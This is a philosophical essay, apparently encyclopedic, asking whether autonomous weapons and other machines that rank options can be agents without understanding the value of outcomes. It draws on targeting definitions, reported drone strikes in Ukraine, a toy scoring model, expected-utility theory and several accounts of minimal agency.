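# Whether an artificial agent must understand the value of outcomes to count as an agent

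## What exactly is being asked?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention by a human operator. *The Unfounded Bias against Autonomous Weapons Systems* defines the term broadly enough to include weapons with a human supervisor who can override them. Suppose that such a weapon, a drone circling above a road, detects two trucks. Its software gives each truck a number, and the drone fires on the truck with the higher number, killing the four people in it. Most people would say that the drone chose that truck. It is much less clear that the drone had any grasp that it was choosing which group of people would die.

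The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. People who accept this definition still disagree about what must happen inside a thing for its movements to count as actions. Many kinds of machines, including chess programs and route planners, rank options and take the top one. Are they agents? Do they act for reasons? Could one of them be a moral agent, something that people can properly praise or blame? Autonomous weapons are the starkest case because the options they rank are people to kill.

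### Three claims that cannot all be true

Each of these claims has serious defenders:

1. Machines such as the drone choose, and whatever chooses is an agent.
2. Agency requires value understanding. An agent must grasp that an outcome matters and why, well enough to weigh it in unfamiliar cases.
3. Machines such as the drone lack value understanding.

Computer scientists generally assume that machines can be agents. Russell and Norvig's classic textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines the field as the study of "agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". In *Interrogating artificial agency*, the philosopher Wong objects that the textbook doesn't defend this premise. Wong also finds it odd that AI researchers attribute agency to machines so freely when they are much more careful about attributing genuine understanding to them.

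The demand for understanding comes from the philosophy of action. According to Wong, most theories of agency require some sort of understanding, because an action is something an agent does for a reason, and acting for a reason requires some intelligence or understanding. One way to turn this into a demand for understanding value is to add that reasons depend on value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes Joseph Raz's view that reasons are facts that make an action good in some respect. On that view, grasping a reason may seem to mean grasping something good about the action. Other philosophers base reasons on the agent's desires, or on what a rational agent would do, and they have less cause to draw that conclusion.

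*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, contains the plainest statement of the claim that machines don't understand value. They hold that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life because such agents have no personal projects and no sense of their own mortality. They grant that engineers could program a weapon with moral rules, but they find it hard to conceive of a weapon that obeys those rules *as* moral rules, different in kind from the rules of a game or for matching shirts and ties.

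Any two of the three claims rule out the third. If the drone is an agent and every agent understands value, then the drone understands value. If the drone is an agent but does not understand value, then an agent need not understand value. If every agent understands value and the drone does not, then the drone is not an agent, so either it does not choose or choosing is not enough for agency.

There are therefore three ways out:

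- Deny that the machine really chooses, or that choosing is enough for agency.
- Deny that agency requires value understanding.
- Deny that the machine, or a more capable successor, lacks value understanding.

Skerker and colleagues report that Michael Robillard takes the first way. He holds that an autonomous weapon makes no genuine decisions of its own and only carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it earlier. Zárdai's position is harder to classify. *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai 2023) defends a notion of agency wide enough to include wolves, machines and even acids, since all of these do things because of how they are structured. Agency in this sense requires no concept of value. Yet Zárdai also holds that only beings with certain further capacities choose or make decisions. So the drone would be an agent, but it would not have chosen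 to fire on the truck.

### Three things that "agent" can mean

The least demanding status is that of a *minimal agent*, something whose behaviour is its own doing and aims at goals. A robot vacuum cleaner is a plausible candidate. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe one that learns a map of the room, checks the floor for dust from time to time and switches itself on or off accordingly. They contrast it with a particle of dust that drafts blow around the same room, perhaps along a similar path. They think agency comes in degrees along several dimensions, including representing the surroundings, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, planning, and learning from results. A motion-sensitive light switch does almost none of this. Theories of minimal agency differ considerably, and some count bacteria as agents but no existing machine.

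*Acting for reasons* is doing something because of a consideration that counts in its favour, not merely being caused to do it. A woman who takes an umbrella because the forecast is for rain acts for a reason. If she sneezes because there is pepper in the air, the pepper explains the sneeze but isn't her reason for sneezing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a finer distinction using Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but he saw her supposed infidelity as his reason for it, and nothing actually justified it. An agent can therefore act for a terrible reason, or for one that rests on a mistake. The dispute about the drone is over whether anything was its reason for firing, since nobody doubts that the higher number explains the shot.

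In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) describes a robot that helps people with their shopping. It sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. Véliz argues that the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot and not a reason, since the robot has no desire to relieve anyone's arms and no idea what aching arms feel like. Someone who thinks that acting for a reason requires less than this will say that the robot responded to just the right consideration.

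A *moral agent* can act for moral reasons and can properly be praised or blamed. Skerker and colleagues illustrate what they call moral maturity with a landlord who is entitled to evict a tenant for unpaid rent but waits because the tenant has fallen seriously ill. Moral maturity includes weighing whether to exercise one's own rights when doing so will hurt someone else. They contrast this with a little boy who refrains from hitting his brother only because he fears the consequences. The boy has a reason, and people might praise him for obedience, but he does not yet show moral maturity.

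Zárdai distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. A typhoon is causally responsible for the trees it brings down. A parent has the responsibility that goes with a role. Moral responsibility makes someone a fitting target of praise or blame. The drone is causally responsible for four deaths, but that doesn't determine whether it can be blamed for them.

These statuses can be ordered so that every moral agent also acts for reasons, and everything that acts for reasons is also a minimal agent. But much of the philosophy of action has no category of minimal agency. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception, action derives from *intentional* action, which is closely connected with acting for reasons. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting there makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. A philosopher who does so may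 agree with Chai and Railton about everything the vacuum cleaner does and still refuse to call it an agent.

### Four relations to value

There is a similar spread in what it takes to be in touch with the worth of an outcome.

A *score* is a number that ranks options so that a system can pick the highest. For example, a thermostat could predict how close each boiler setting would bring the room to 20 degrees in half an hour, score the settings by closeness, and pick the one with the highest score. It could do this without understanding why anyone would want a warm room.

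A *value representation* is an internal state, separate from any one action, that stands for how good an outcome is and plays a part in choosing. If a rat learns that a certain food is good to eat and stores that fact apart from the route it took, it can use the fact again when the food is at the end of a different maze or behind a lever.

*Value understanding* is grasping that an outcome matters and why, well enough to weigh it in unfamiliar cases. For example, a patient in pain refuses morphine because her son is flying in that evening and she wants to be clear-headed for his visit. The ward's protocol doesn't cover this situation, but her nurse understands how much both pain relief and the visit matter to her, and suggests a smaller dose now and a larger one after he leaves.

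*Valuing* is caring about an outcome, so that it matters to the one who chooses. A parent grieving for a child still values the child's life deeply, though there may be no options left to rank and no decision left for that valuing to guide. The nurse, at the end of a double shift, might fully understand what the visit means but feel very little about it, though some philosophers doubt that someone who had never cared about anything could have such understanding.

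Véliz relies on the difference between scoring and valuing. Véliz writes that for an algorithm that feels nothing, values can at most be items on a list, perhaps with a number for each one's weight. Valuing is complicated in humans because they treat things as valuable in several ways at once. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, lists choices, evaluative attitudes such as desires and beliefs about what is good, value representations below the level of the person's own attitudes, and dispositions to take pleasure in things. For example, there is no single answer to how much a smoker values a cigarette that she lights while wishing she did not want it.

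Feeling enters the debate mostly through valuing. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting coffee or having a toothache. Chai and Railton distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, the capacity to represent one's own mental states and use this self-awareness to guide thought and action. They see little reason at present to credit existing AI agents with phenomenal consciousness, and they add that very little is known about its physical basis or what it contributes to thinking. None of the four relations includes phenomenal consciousness by definition, so the claim that valuing or value understanding depends on it needs an argument.

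### Value for whom?

"Value" is ambiguous in another way. When a burglar takes a laptop, the theft may be good for the burglar (*value for the chooser*) and bad for the owner (*value for those affected*), and it is morally wrong (*moral value*). A creature might be sensitive to one of these kinds of value and not the others. A hungry dog, for example, has a sense of what a sausage is worth to the dog.

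The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) distinguishes uses of "good" in a way that helps with machines. "It is good for him to talk to her" is about a person's welfare. "It is good that you came" is about what is good, without specifying for whom. "That is a good knife" rates the knife as a knife. A high score for a strike looks most like the rating of a knife, since it records how well the strike would serve a purpose that engineers and commanders supplied. People can also say that dry weather or regular maintenance is good for the drone, but this need not mean that the drone has a welfare, since people say in the same way that an outfit will not be good for a tan line.

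Even a human life can be high in reward without being good. In Butlin's discussion, human reward functions describe our inborn tendency to treat things such as food or injury as good or bad when we learn what to value. On one theory of how reward works, direct stimulation of the brain could give someone a life very high in reward. Many philosophers think a life of merely simulated experience would not be good, and Butlin advises being wary of any measure on which such lives would score highly.

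So "the drone does not understand value" could mean that it does not grasp what is good for itself, or what the people in the truck stand to lose, or whether killing them is wrong. Skerker and colleagues connect the three. They hold that I can appreciate how much another person's life matters to him only if I have first felt how much mine matters to me, and that moral understanding starts from that appreciation. An opponent who thinks a being could learn the worth of other lives without having anything at stake itself will reject the first of these claims.

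### How the levels slide

Much of the dispute arises because writers move between these levels without saying so. The verb "choose" causes much of the confusion. Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, has written of their capacity to "choose their own targets", and Véliz objects that the language of moral decision-making suits only moral agents. Noel Sharkey, whom Véliz quotes, calls such words "linguistic Trojan horses", because a reader who accepts one also accepts a set of related human concepts that have no counterpart in the machine. The military definition uses "select", which implies less. Zárdai points out that several animals and ordinary industrial robots can satisfy technical notions of autonomy like this one, so meeting the definition doesn't establish whether a weapon is the kind of thing that may decide to kill.

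People can also mistake a denial of moral agency for a denial of agency altogether. Véliz concludes that beings that do not value cannot act for *moral* reasons. That argument does not rule out algorithms being agents of some other sort, and Véliz roughly defines an agent as just an entity that can be the source of action. Skerker and colleagues use the phrase "artificial agents" while denying, in the same sentence, that these machines understand the value of human life at all.

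When "agent" shifts its meaning in this way, the three claims may no longer conflict. A computer scientist can be right that the drone is a minimal agent, and a philosopher can be right that moral agents must understand value, even if the drone doesn't understand value. The claims contradict each other only if "agent" has the same sense in all of them, and which claim looks doubtful depends on that sense. For minimal agents, the requirement to understand value seems too strong, at least to anyone who counts bacteria among them. For moral agents, the claim that today's weapons qualify seems far-fetched. For agents that act for reasons, it is harder to say which claim to reject.

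Discussions of value can also confuse performing well with understanding. Skerker and colleagues consider the objection that a weapon able to follow the laws of war must already appreciate the value of life, because those laws require it to judge whether the expected civilian deaths are out of proportion to the military gain. They respond by distinguishing kinds of mistake. A soldier can take a camera for a gun, react a moment too late, or see all the facts correctly and still weigh them wrongly. They argue that a machine that made far fewer mistakes of perception and execution could match soldiers' overall record and still lack some of the capacities that moral agency requires.

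## How can an autonomous weapon choose a target without understanding what a life is worth?

An autonomous weapon can choose a target without understanding what a life is worth because people make most of the choices before they launch it. The weapon only has to find something that fits a description and attack it.

### From launch to attack

Once someone activates the weapon, its sensors collect data such as video, heat or radio signals. Software picks out possible targets and classifies them, for example as a truck, a tree or a person. It then calculates how closely each candidate matches a *target profile*, a stored description of what the weapon should attack. If the match is close enough, the weapon tracks the candidate and attacks it. Otherwise it keeps searching.

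In simplified terms, an autonomous weapon matches what its sensors pick up against a profile that its operators supplied. There is no official list of the steps. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports a widespread working assumption that these weapons don't define their own sets of targets.

Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes two weapons that armed forces already have. One is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that destroys radars by diving into them. Soldiers can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. The drone circles, searches for radar signals, and compares any it finds with a library of signals from hostile air-defence systems. It dives when it finds a match, but breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

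The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, leaves more of the targeting to the machine. In one mode, its software learns before the strike what certain types of target look like, then searches the camera's view for something similar. A camera can't detect whether something is a lawful military target, so the software relies on features that usually go with being one, which can lead to mistakes. Sari points out that even though mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, the software must still determine whether the thing in view is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van.

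Before a Harpy takes off, people have decided that active enemy radars are lawful targets, compiled the library of signals, set how close a match must be, and chosen where to send the drone. The drone then collects signals, checks them against the library, and selects a particular radar. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the similar example of a weapon programmed to destroy enemy tanks. Its programming restricts it to tanks, but it would be hard to predict which tank it will attack, or where and when.

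Other choices come even earlier. In NATO's targeting procedure, political guidance determines which sets of targets anyone may consider. Staff then gather intelligence, check that each target is lawful, and prioritize the targets. Sari expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will take on only some of the tasks near the end of this process.

Even the confidence required for a match reflects a judgement about value. Suppose engineers think that hitting a civilian vehicle by mistake is nine times as bad as hitting an enemy launcher is good. If *p* is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, an attack is worth making only when *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 9, so *p* must be above 0.9. Engineers who think the mistake is 99 times as bad will require 0.99. The finished weapon can apply the 0.9 threshold without storing the comparison that produced it or any reason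 why hitting civilians is bad.

### What the official definitions require

The key words in the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon are "select and engage". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same words. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from governments and international organisations, including a 2016 ICRC version that explains "select" as "search for or detect, identify, track, select". Apart from "select" itself, which repeats the term, these are technical functions that an engineer could test one by one.

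In everyday English, to select something is to choose it over alternatives, and Sari notes that this requires several candidates and some criteria for telling them apart. But a Harpy compares one radar with a library and attacks if they match, so it may never compare two radars with each other. Governments also haven't settled whether "select" includes the operator's choice of a category or only the weapon's search for a member of it.

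Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the American and ICRC approach the standard view. They point out that it implies nothing about what else the weapon can do, so a purely mechanical device can satisfy it. Even a landmine does, since it explodes under whoever steps on it without further action by the people who laid it. They also observe that combat dogs and even individual soldiers could count as autonomous weapon systems. If both a landmine and a soldier meet a definition, meeting it can't show that something is an agent.

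Governments have spent years working on their own definition of an autonomous weapon in a United Nations group of experts. The group dropped the word "identify" from the definition in May 2025 and restored it in December. Under the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December draft, a weapon counts as autonomous even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. That makes sense, because almost no weapon would qualify otherwise. The ICRC (2026) called the definition in the group's July 2026 report workable and urged governments not to weaken it.

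NATO's language sounds more like a description of an agent. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, NATO defines an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters". But NATO introduces the term to contrast such systems with automated ones, which follow fixed rules and so are less flexible and more predictable. The definition leaves open whose desires the "desired goals" come from. Israel objected to this sort of language in 2018, telling the UN that nobody should regard these weapons as "deciding" anything, because humans always make the decisions.

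Britain used to have a much stricter definition, which required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and so excluded landmines. The government has since relaxed it. But even the old definition only required the machine to understand what its commander wanted, which a loyal but callous soldier could do without understanding what a life is worth.

### Have such weapons killed people?

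Armed forces have used automatic defences for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy introduced in 1980, searches for, tracks and fires on incoming threats without operator input during the engagement. According to Sari, militaries have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Evidence about autonomous weapons that have killed people is scarcer, and most of it became public only in 2026.

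The earliest case that looks credible took place near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, around 2024. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a *New Scientist* report in which Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, confirmed the test. Ten small drones flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

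This account depends heavily on one manufacturer, who also thinks Ukraine should relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. If it is accurate, the drones had very little to evaluate, because people had picked an area and treated everything in it as a target.

The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* investigated the attack, and the independent Russian news outlet Meduza sets out the evidence in *NYT* (2026). The drones carried cameras but had no antennas to communicate with an operator. The one that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. Ukrainian experts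 said they could read the code and see from it what kinds of targets the software had learned to recognise and attack.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports on what experts think were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop. They believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station, and that the drone picks its final target, perhaps a propane tank, as it gets close.

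One reason for caution is that the technical findings come from Ukrainian experts and officials, who represent one side in the war. Another is that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, although reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering, but weaker evidence about how the software picked its target. The experts' reading of the code matters most for determining how it did that.

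It also seems unlikely that the drone selected any of the people it killed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks, and that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

Other Russian drones may work in a similar way. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian analysis of captured V2U drones, which lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Observers had also seen drones of this type select targets independently. But in most uses of machine vision in the war, an operator chooses the target and the drone then locks on to it for the last part of the flight, so the drone doesn't meet the standard definition of an autonomous weapon.

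Nothing in these accounts suggests that any of the drones estimated how many people an explosion would kill. So in the real cases, the drones may have been able to choose targets without understanding the value of a life because that value played no part in the choice. A weapon that did take deaths into account would be a harder case.

### A weapon that counts deaths

Imagine an autonomous weapon that can fire on a truck now, wait for a better moment, or withdraw. Its software scores each option and takes the highest. For firing, the formula is:

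score = (probability of a hit × gain from a hit) − (expected bystander deaths × weight per death)

The engineers have set the gain from destroying the truck at 10 and the weight per death at 6. The software estimates a 0.8 probability that a shot would destroy the truck and 0.5 expected bystander deaths, which could mean a one-in-two chance of killing one person. Firing therefore scores (0.8 × 10) − (0.5 × 6) = 5. Waiting scores 3, because the software estimates a 0.3 probability of destroying the truck later with nobody nearby. Withdrawing scores 0. The weapon fires because firing has the highest score.

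If the engineers had set the weight per death at 20, firing would have scored 8 − 10 = −2, and the weapon would have waited. The choice changes at a weight of 10, where firing and waiting both score 3. The table shows these two cases and the results of other changes.

| Version of the program | Fire | Wait | Withdraw | What the weapon does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 6 per death | 5 | 3 | 0 | Fires |
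| Weight of 20 per death | −2 | 3 | 0 | Waits |
| Weight of 6, every score multiplied by 100, plus 7 | 507 | 307 | 7 | Fires |
| Weight of 6, "deaths" renamed "paint used" | 5 | 3 | 0 | Fires |
| Weight of 6, all signs reversed | −5 | −3 | 0 | Withdraws |

The weight on each death affects the weapon's choice only through its size relative to the other numbers, so it doesn't measure how much the weapon cares about people. Raising the weight alone from 6 to 20 saves lives. But multiplying every number by 100 raises the weight to 600 without changing the weapon's choices, because the gain from a hit also rises, to 1,000.

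Renaming "deaths" as "paint used" makes no difference either. The program could then control a robot deciding whether to paint a fence now, wait for drier weather, or go home. It would multiply half a litre of paint by 6, subtract the result from 8, and start painting.

The part of the program that finds the highest number works the same way if an engineer reverses the signs. Reversing all of them makes the weapon choose whatever it had previously ranked last. If the engineer reverses only the sign in front of the deaths, firing scores 8 + 3 = 11, and between two otherwise identical trucks the weapon will attack the one with more people around it.

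The 0.8 and the 0.5 in the formula are predictions, which better sensors or more data could improve. The 10 and the 6 are values that the engineers typed in. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026), a general account of how to design such systems, makes the same distinction. A model of the world can help predict what might happen, but it can't settle what an agent should do or how to trade one goal against another. Some systems learn their values from experience rather than from engineers, and they need separate treatment.

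Engineers could also add a strict rule, such as never firing when the expected deaths are above 0.4. Sifakis calls a constraint that a system must respect at all times an *invariant goal*. The rule would remove firing from the weapon's options, so the weapon would wait regardless of the weight assigned to each death. But the program can obey this rule just by checking whether one number is bigger than another.

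### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Economists would call the scores *utilities*. A system maximises *expected utility* if, for each option, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Some people think that anything with a utility function has values, and that anything with values must have some understanding of what it values. A famous theorem can seem to support the first claim.

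John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It assumes that the preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: a chooser who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
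- *Continuity*: if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the chooser prefers A to B, then mixing both with the same chance of C doesn't change the preference.

If a chooser's preferences meet these four conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Anything that ranks lotteries by expected utility also meets all four conditions.

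The theorem also explains why multiplying by 100 and adding 7 changed nothing. The utilities are fixed only up to a choice of scale and starting point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Other changes can alter the choice even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. Suppose that three outcomes have utilities of 0, 4 and 10. An even chance of 0 or 10 has an expected utility of 5, which is better than a certain 4. If each utility is replaced with its square root, the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.6, which is worse than the certain outcome's 2. The utilities therefore determine which risks are worth taking as well as how the outcomes rank. Once the software has calculated a final score for each option, however, only the order of those scores affects the choice.

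None of the four conditions requires understanding, because they apply only to the pattern of a chooser's preferences, not to what produces it. If engineers replaced the weapon's software with an enormous table listing every situation and the old software's response to it, the weapon would make the same choices, so the same utility function would describe them. Yet it would never calculate a utility or estimate how many people were going to die. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that the chooser uses one or knows what the numbers are for.

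People can also understand what they are choosing between without having a utility function of this kind. The French economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with a pair of choices. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences, because the first requires 11% of the utility of $1 million to be greater than 10% of the utility of $5 million plus 1% of the utility of nothing, and the second requires it to be smaller. These people may be making a mistake, but it would be odd to conclude that they don't understand what money is worth.

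### Does relabelling show that the weapon understands nothing?

Changing the label from "deaths" to "paint used" suggests a quick argument that the weapon doesn't understand it is weighing deaths. It makes the same choices under either label, so the fact that the number stands for deaths doesn't affect its choices.

One reply is that the number stands for deaths because the weapon's sensors connect it to people, whatever its label. Variable names help programmers, and compilers often discard them before the program runs. The number rises when three people walk up to the truck, but not when someone spills a can of paint. Similarly, relabeling a thermometer "price of eggs" would not make it measure the price of eggs. To make the weapon's number track paint, an engineer would have to connect it to something that measures paint, and the weapon would then behave very differently around people.

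This reply is right that the number of expected deaths represents something, but it doesn't work so well for the weight. The sensors help to explain why the program contains 0.5 and not 0.1, but they have nothing to do with why it contains 6 and not 20. An engineer could change the 6 to a 20, or reverse its sign, without affecting the sensors. At most, then, the sensors give the weapon information about how many people are likely to die, but not about why that would be bad.

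Another reply is that the same argument would rule out understanding in people. In 1714 the philosopher Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking around inside would see parts pushing against one another and nothing that explained a perception. The same is true of brains. A complete list of which of the nurse's neurons fired, and when, as she adjusted her patient's morphine before the son's visit would leave out the visit and why it matters. Someone could rename every item on the list without changing anything she did. But she does understand why the visit matters, so a low-level description that leaves out understanding can't show that there is none.

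A defender of the argument could answer that the nurse and the weapon differ. The weapon's whole method of choosing can be written in a few lines, none of which seems to involve understanding, whereas nobody has a complete account of how the nurse's brain works. The nurse also shows her understanding by dealing well with an unfamiliar case.

The imaginary weapon can't do that. Suppose the truck is carrying a generator to a hospital that has lost power, and no bystanders are on the road. With 0 expected bystander deaths, firing scores 8, so the weapon fires, even though dozens of patients may die that night. Engineers could add a term for generators, but then a truck full of insulin would cause the same problem. This is good evidence that the weapon doesn't understand the value of outcomes.

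However, that evidence comes from what the weapon fails to do, not from the relabelling. A much more capable system might recognise the generator, work out what would happen at the hospital and hold its fire, and an engineer could rename its variables just as easily. Since relabelling has the same result for both systems, we can't use it to tell whether either of them understands anything.

In the example, the weapon ranked three options and took the first. If choosing means no more than that, a chooser must be able to order its options but doesn't need to understand what makes one better than another. Someone who thinks choosing involves more can accept every step of the example and still deny that the weapon chooses.

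## What is the least a thing must do to be an agent?

Whether a weapon that takes the highest score has chosen anything depends partly on what an agent is. Several accounts of agency require little of an agent, and applying them to the same three examples shows how they differ. The first example is a plain thermostat, which turns the boiler on below 20 degrees and off above it. The second is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. It swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles into a random new direction, and sets off again. It tumbles less often while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, so it drifts towards the source without any information about where the source is. The third is a weapon, the Harpy drone, which hunts for radars by matching their signals to a library.

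### Responding, starting up and adapting

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) require that an agent be able to change its state in response to a stimulus (*interactivity*), change its state without a stimulus (*autonomy*), and change the rules by which its state changes (*adaptability*). They deliberately leave out mental states.

The thermostat is interactive, but it does nothing until the temperature changes, and its rule stays fixed. A model that learned when a household gets up would come closer to qualifying. The Harpy responds to signals and keeps searching when there are none, but it isn't adaptable if its library and matching rule stay the same throughout the flight. The bacterium seems to have all three abilities. It tumbles without prompting, and after a while in a sugary spot its sensors become less sensitive, so it responds to further increases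 rather than to the amount already there.

These verdicts depend on the observer, because Floridi and Sanders make agency relative to a *level of abstraction*, the set of features that an observer chooses to track. Someone who tracks only the bacterium's movements sees its rule for tumbling change. Someone who also tracks the chemistry of its sensors can see a single unchanging rule that takes the state of the sensors as one of its inputs. Similarly, a weapon whose software learned from images before engineers froze it is adaptable if the observer includes the training, but not if the observer looks only at the flight.

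Floridi and Sanders also argue that something without mental states can even be a moral agent, good if all its actions stay within a moral threshold and evil if any of them crosses it. But *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses their own method to argue that a program running from a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, because it looks quite different from a human being to its designer. On this view, the designer is responsible for what the program does.

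Another objection is that the conditions count too many things as agents. Figà-Talamanca argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that the tentacles of an octopus satisfy all three. Most people would say that the octopus is the agent and the tentacle is part of it, but nothing in the conditions picks out the whole animal.

### Being predictable as something with goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test is whether people can predict a thing's behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. He calls this taking the *intentional stance*, and he counts anything that people can predict in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (quoted in Popa, *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). The crew of a radar station could take this stance towards a Harpy by supposing that it wants to hit a transmitting radar, and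 switch theirs off. This works even if nobody in the crew knows how the software runs.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts this as the most basic level of having goals. Bacteria and chess programs qualify, but pocket calculators don't. A calculator gives correct answers, but it has no state that it returns to when disturbed, so crediting it with a goal doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. A thermostat does have such a state, since it brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. But it only just qualifies, because saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees lets us predict hardly anything that we couldn't predict from its switching rule.

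On Dung's reading of Dennett, the patterns are there in the behaviour whether or not anyone adopts the stance, although Dennett can sound as if he makes agency a matter of opinion. Timaite and Castelle come much closer to that view in *Agents without Agency*. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give a system rather than a property of it, and that companies can use the label to shift blame on to their products. That is a good reason to be careful with the word. But the Harpy circles and dives the same way whatever people call it, and we could still ask what it has in common with a bacterium if everyone stopped using the word "agent".

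### Guiding one's own movements

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking with a spider whose legs move because a boy has tied strings to them. The legs might move in the same pattern both times, but only the walking spider guides them. Guiding a movement includes being ready to correct it if something interferes. Frankfurt thought that people and spiders both guide their movements, though a spider can't reflect on what it is doing. A mechanism inside a creature can also make corrections that the creature doesn't guide, as when a person's pupils widen in dim light.

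Tyler Burge's account of *primitive agency* relies on a similar distinction between a whole creature and its parts. Primitive agency is behaviour of the whole organism that comes from its central capacities for coordinating what it does. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, shows primitive agency when it swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. It doesn't need to perceive or represent anything. But it is hard to say what "central" means in a creature with no brain.

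Neither account makes clear whether the Harpy is an agent. If a crosswind pushes the drone off course, its autopilot brings it back. The drone could be guiding itself, like the spider, or it could merely contain a mechanism that makes corrections, like the eye. The thermostat seems an easier case because it is little more than such a mechanism.

Zárdai's account of the difference between doing something and having it happen to you does not mention guidance. If a dog jumps on me and I fall on to the bed, my abilities play no part in the fall. If my niece shoots me with an imaginary gun and I pretend to fall, I use my balance and coordination, though I may land in the same place. For Zárdai, a thing acts when it exercises capacities that it has because of its overall structure, so even planets act when they orbit their suns. Planets have no goals, so agency in this sense requires less than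 minimal agency does.

This broad view of agency is in tension with Zárdai's view that only some agents can choose, though the two are consistent, because an acid that dissolves something acts without choosing. Zárdai introduces the capacities for choosing together with those for moral responsibility, and holds that animals are not morally responsible. But when a wolf turns away from a healthy deer to chase a limping one, it is hard to believe that the wolf didn't choose its prey. Yet it didn't, if choosing requires everything that responsibility requires. If choosing requires less, some machines may already be able to do it.

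### Having norms of one's own

*Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, gives the most demanding of these accounts. It belongs to the *enactivist* tradition, which explains minds through how living things maintain themselves. On this account, an agent must be an individual, be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings, and regulate what it does by its own norms.

To be an individual, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because someone groups them together. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, without end. A cell needs no observer because it keeps making the membrane that separates it from everything else.

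Being an active source is harder to define. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Barandiaran and colleagues' answer is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. In slightly simplified notation, with *S* for the state of the agent and *E* for the state of its environment:

- d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
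- d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)
- Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical. Each side changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions *Q*. The third breaks the symmetry, because for some stretch of time the agent's state alters some of those conditions. For example, the physics is nearly the same for someone diving off a cliff as for someone falling off it, but just before the drop, the diver's muscles changed the conditions from standing on rock to falling freely. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this part of the definition is incomplete, since the person building the model often decides what counts as a condition and what counts as part of the state.

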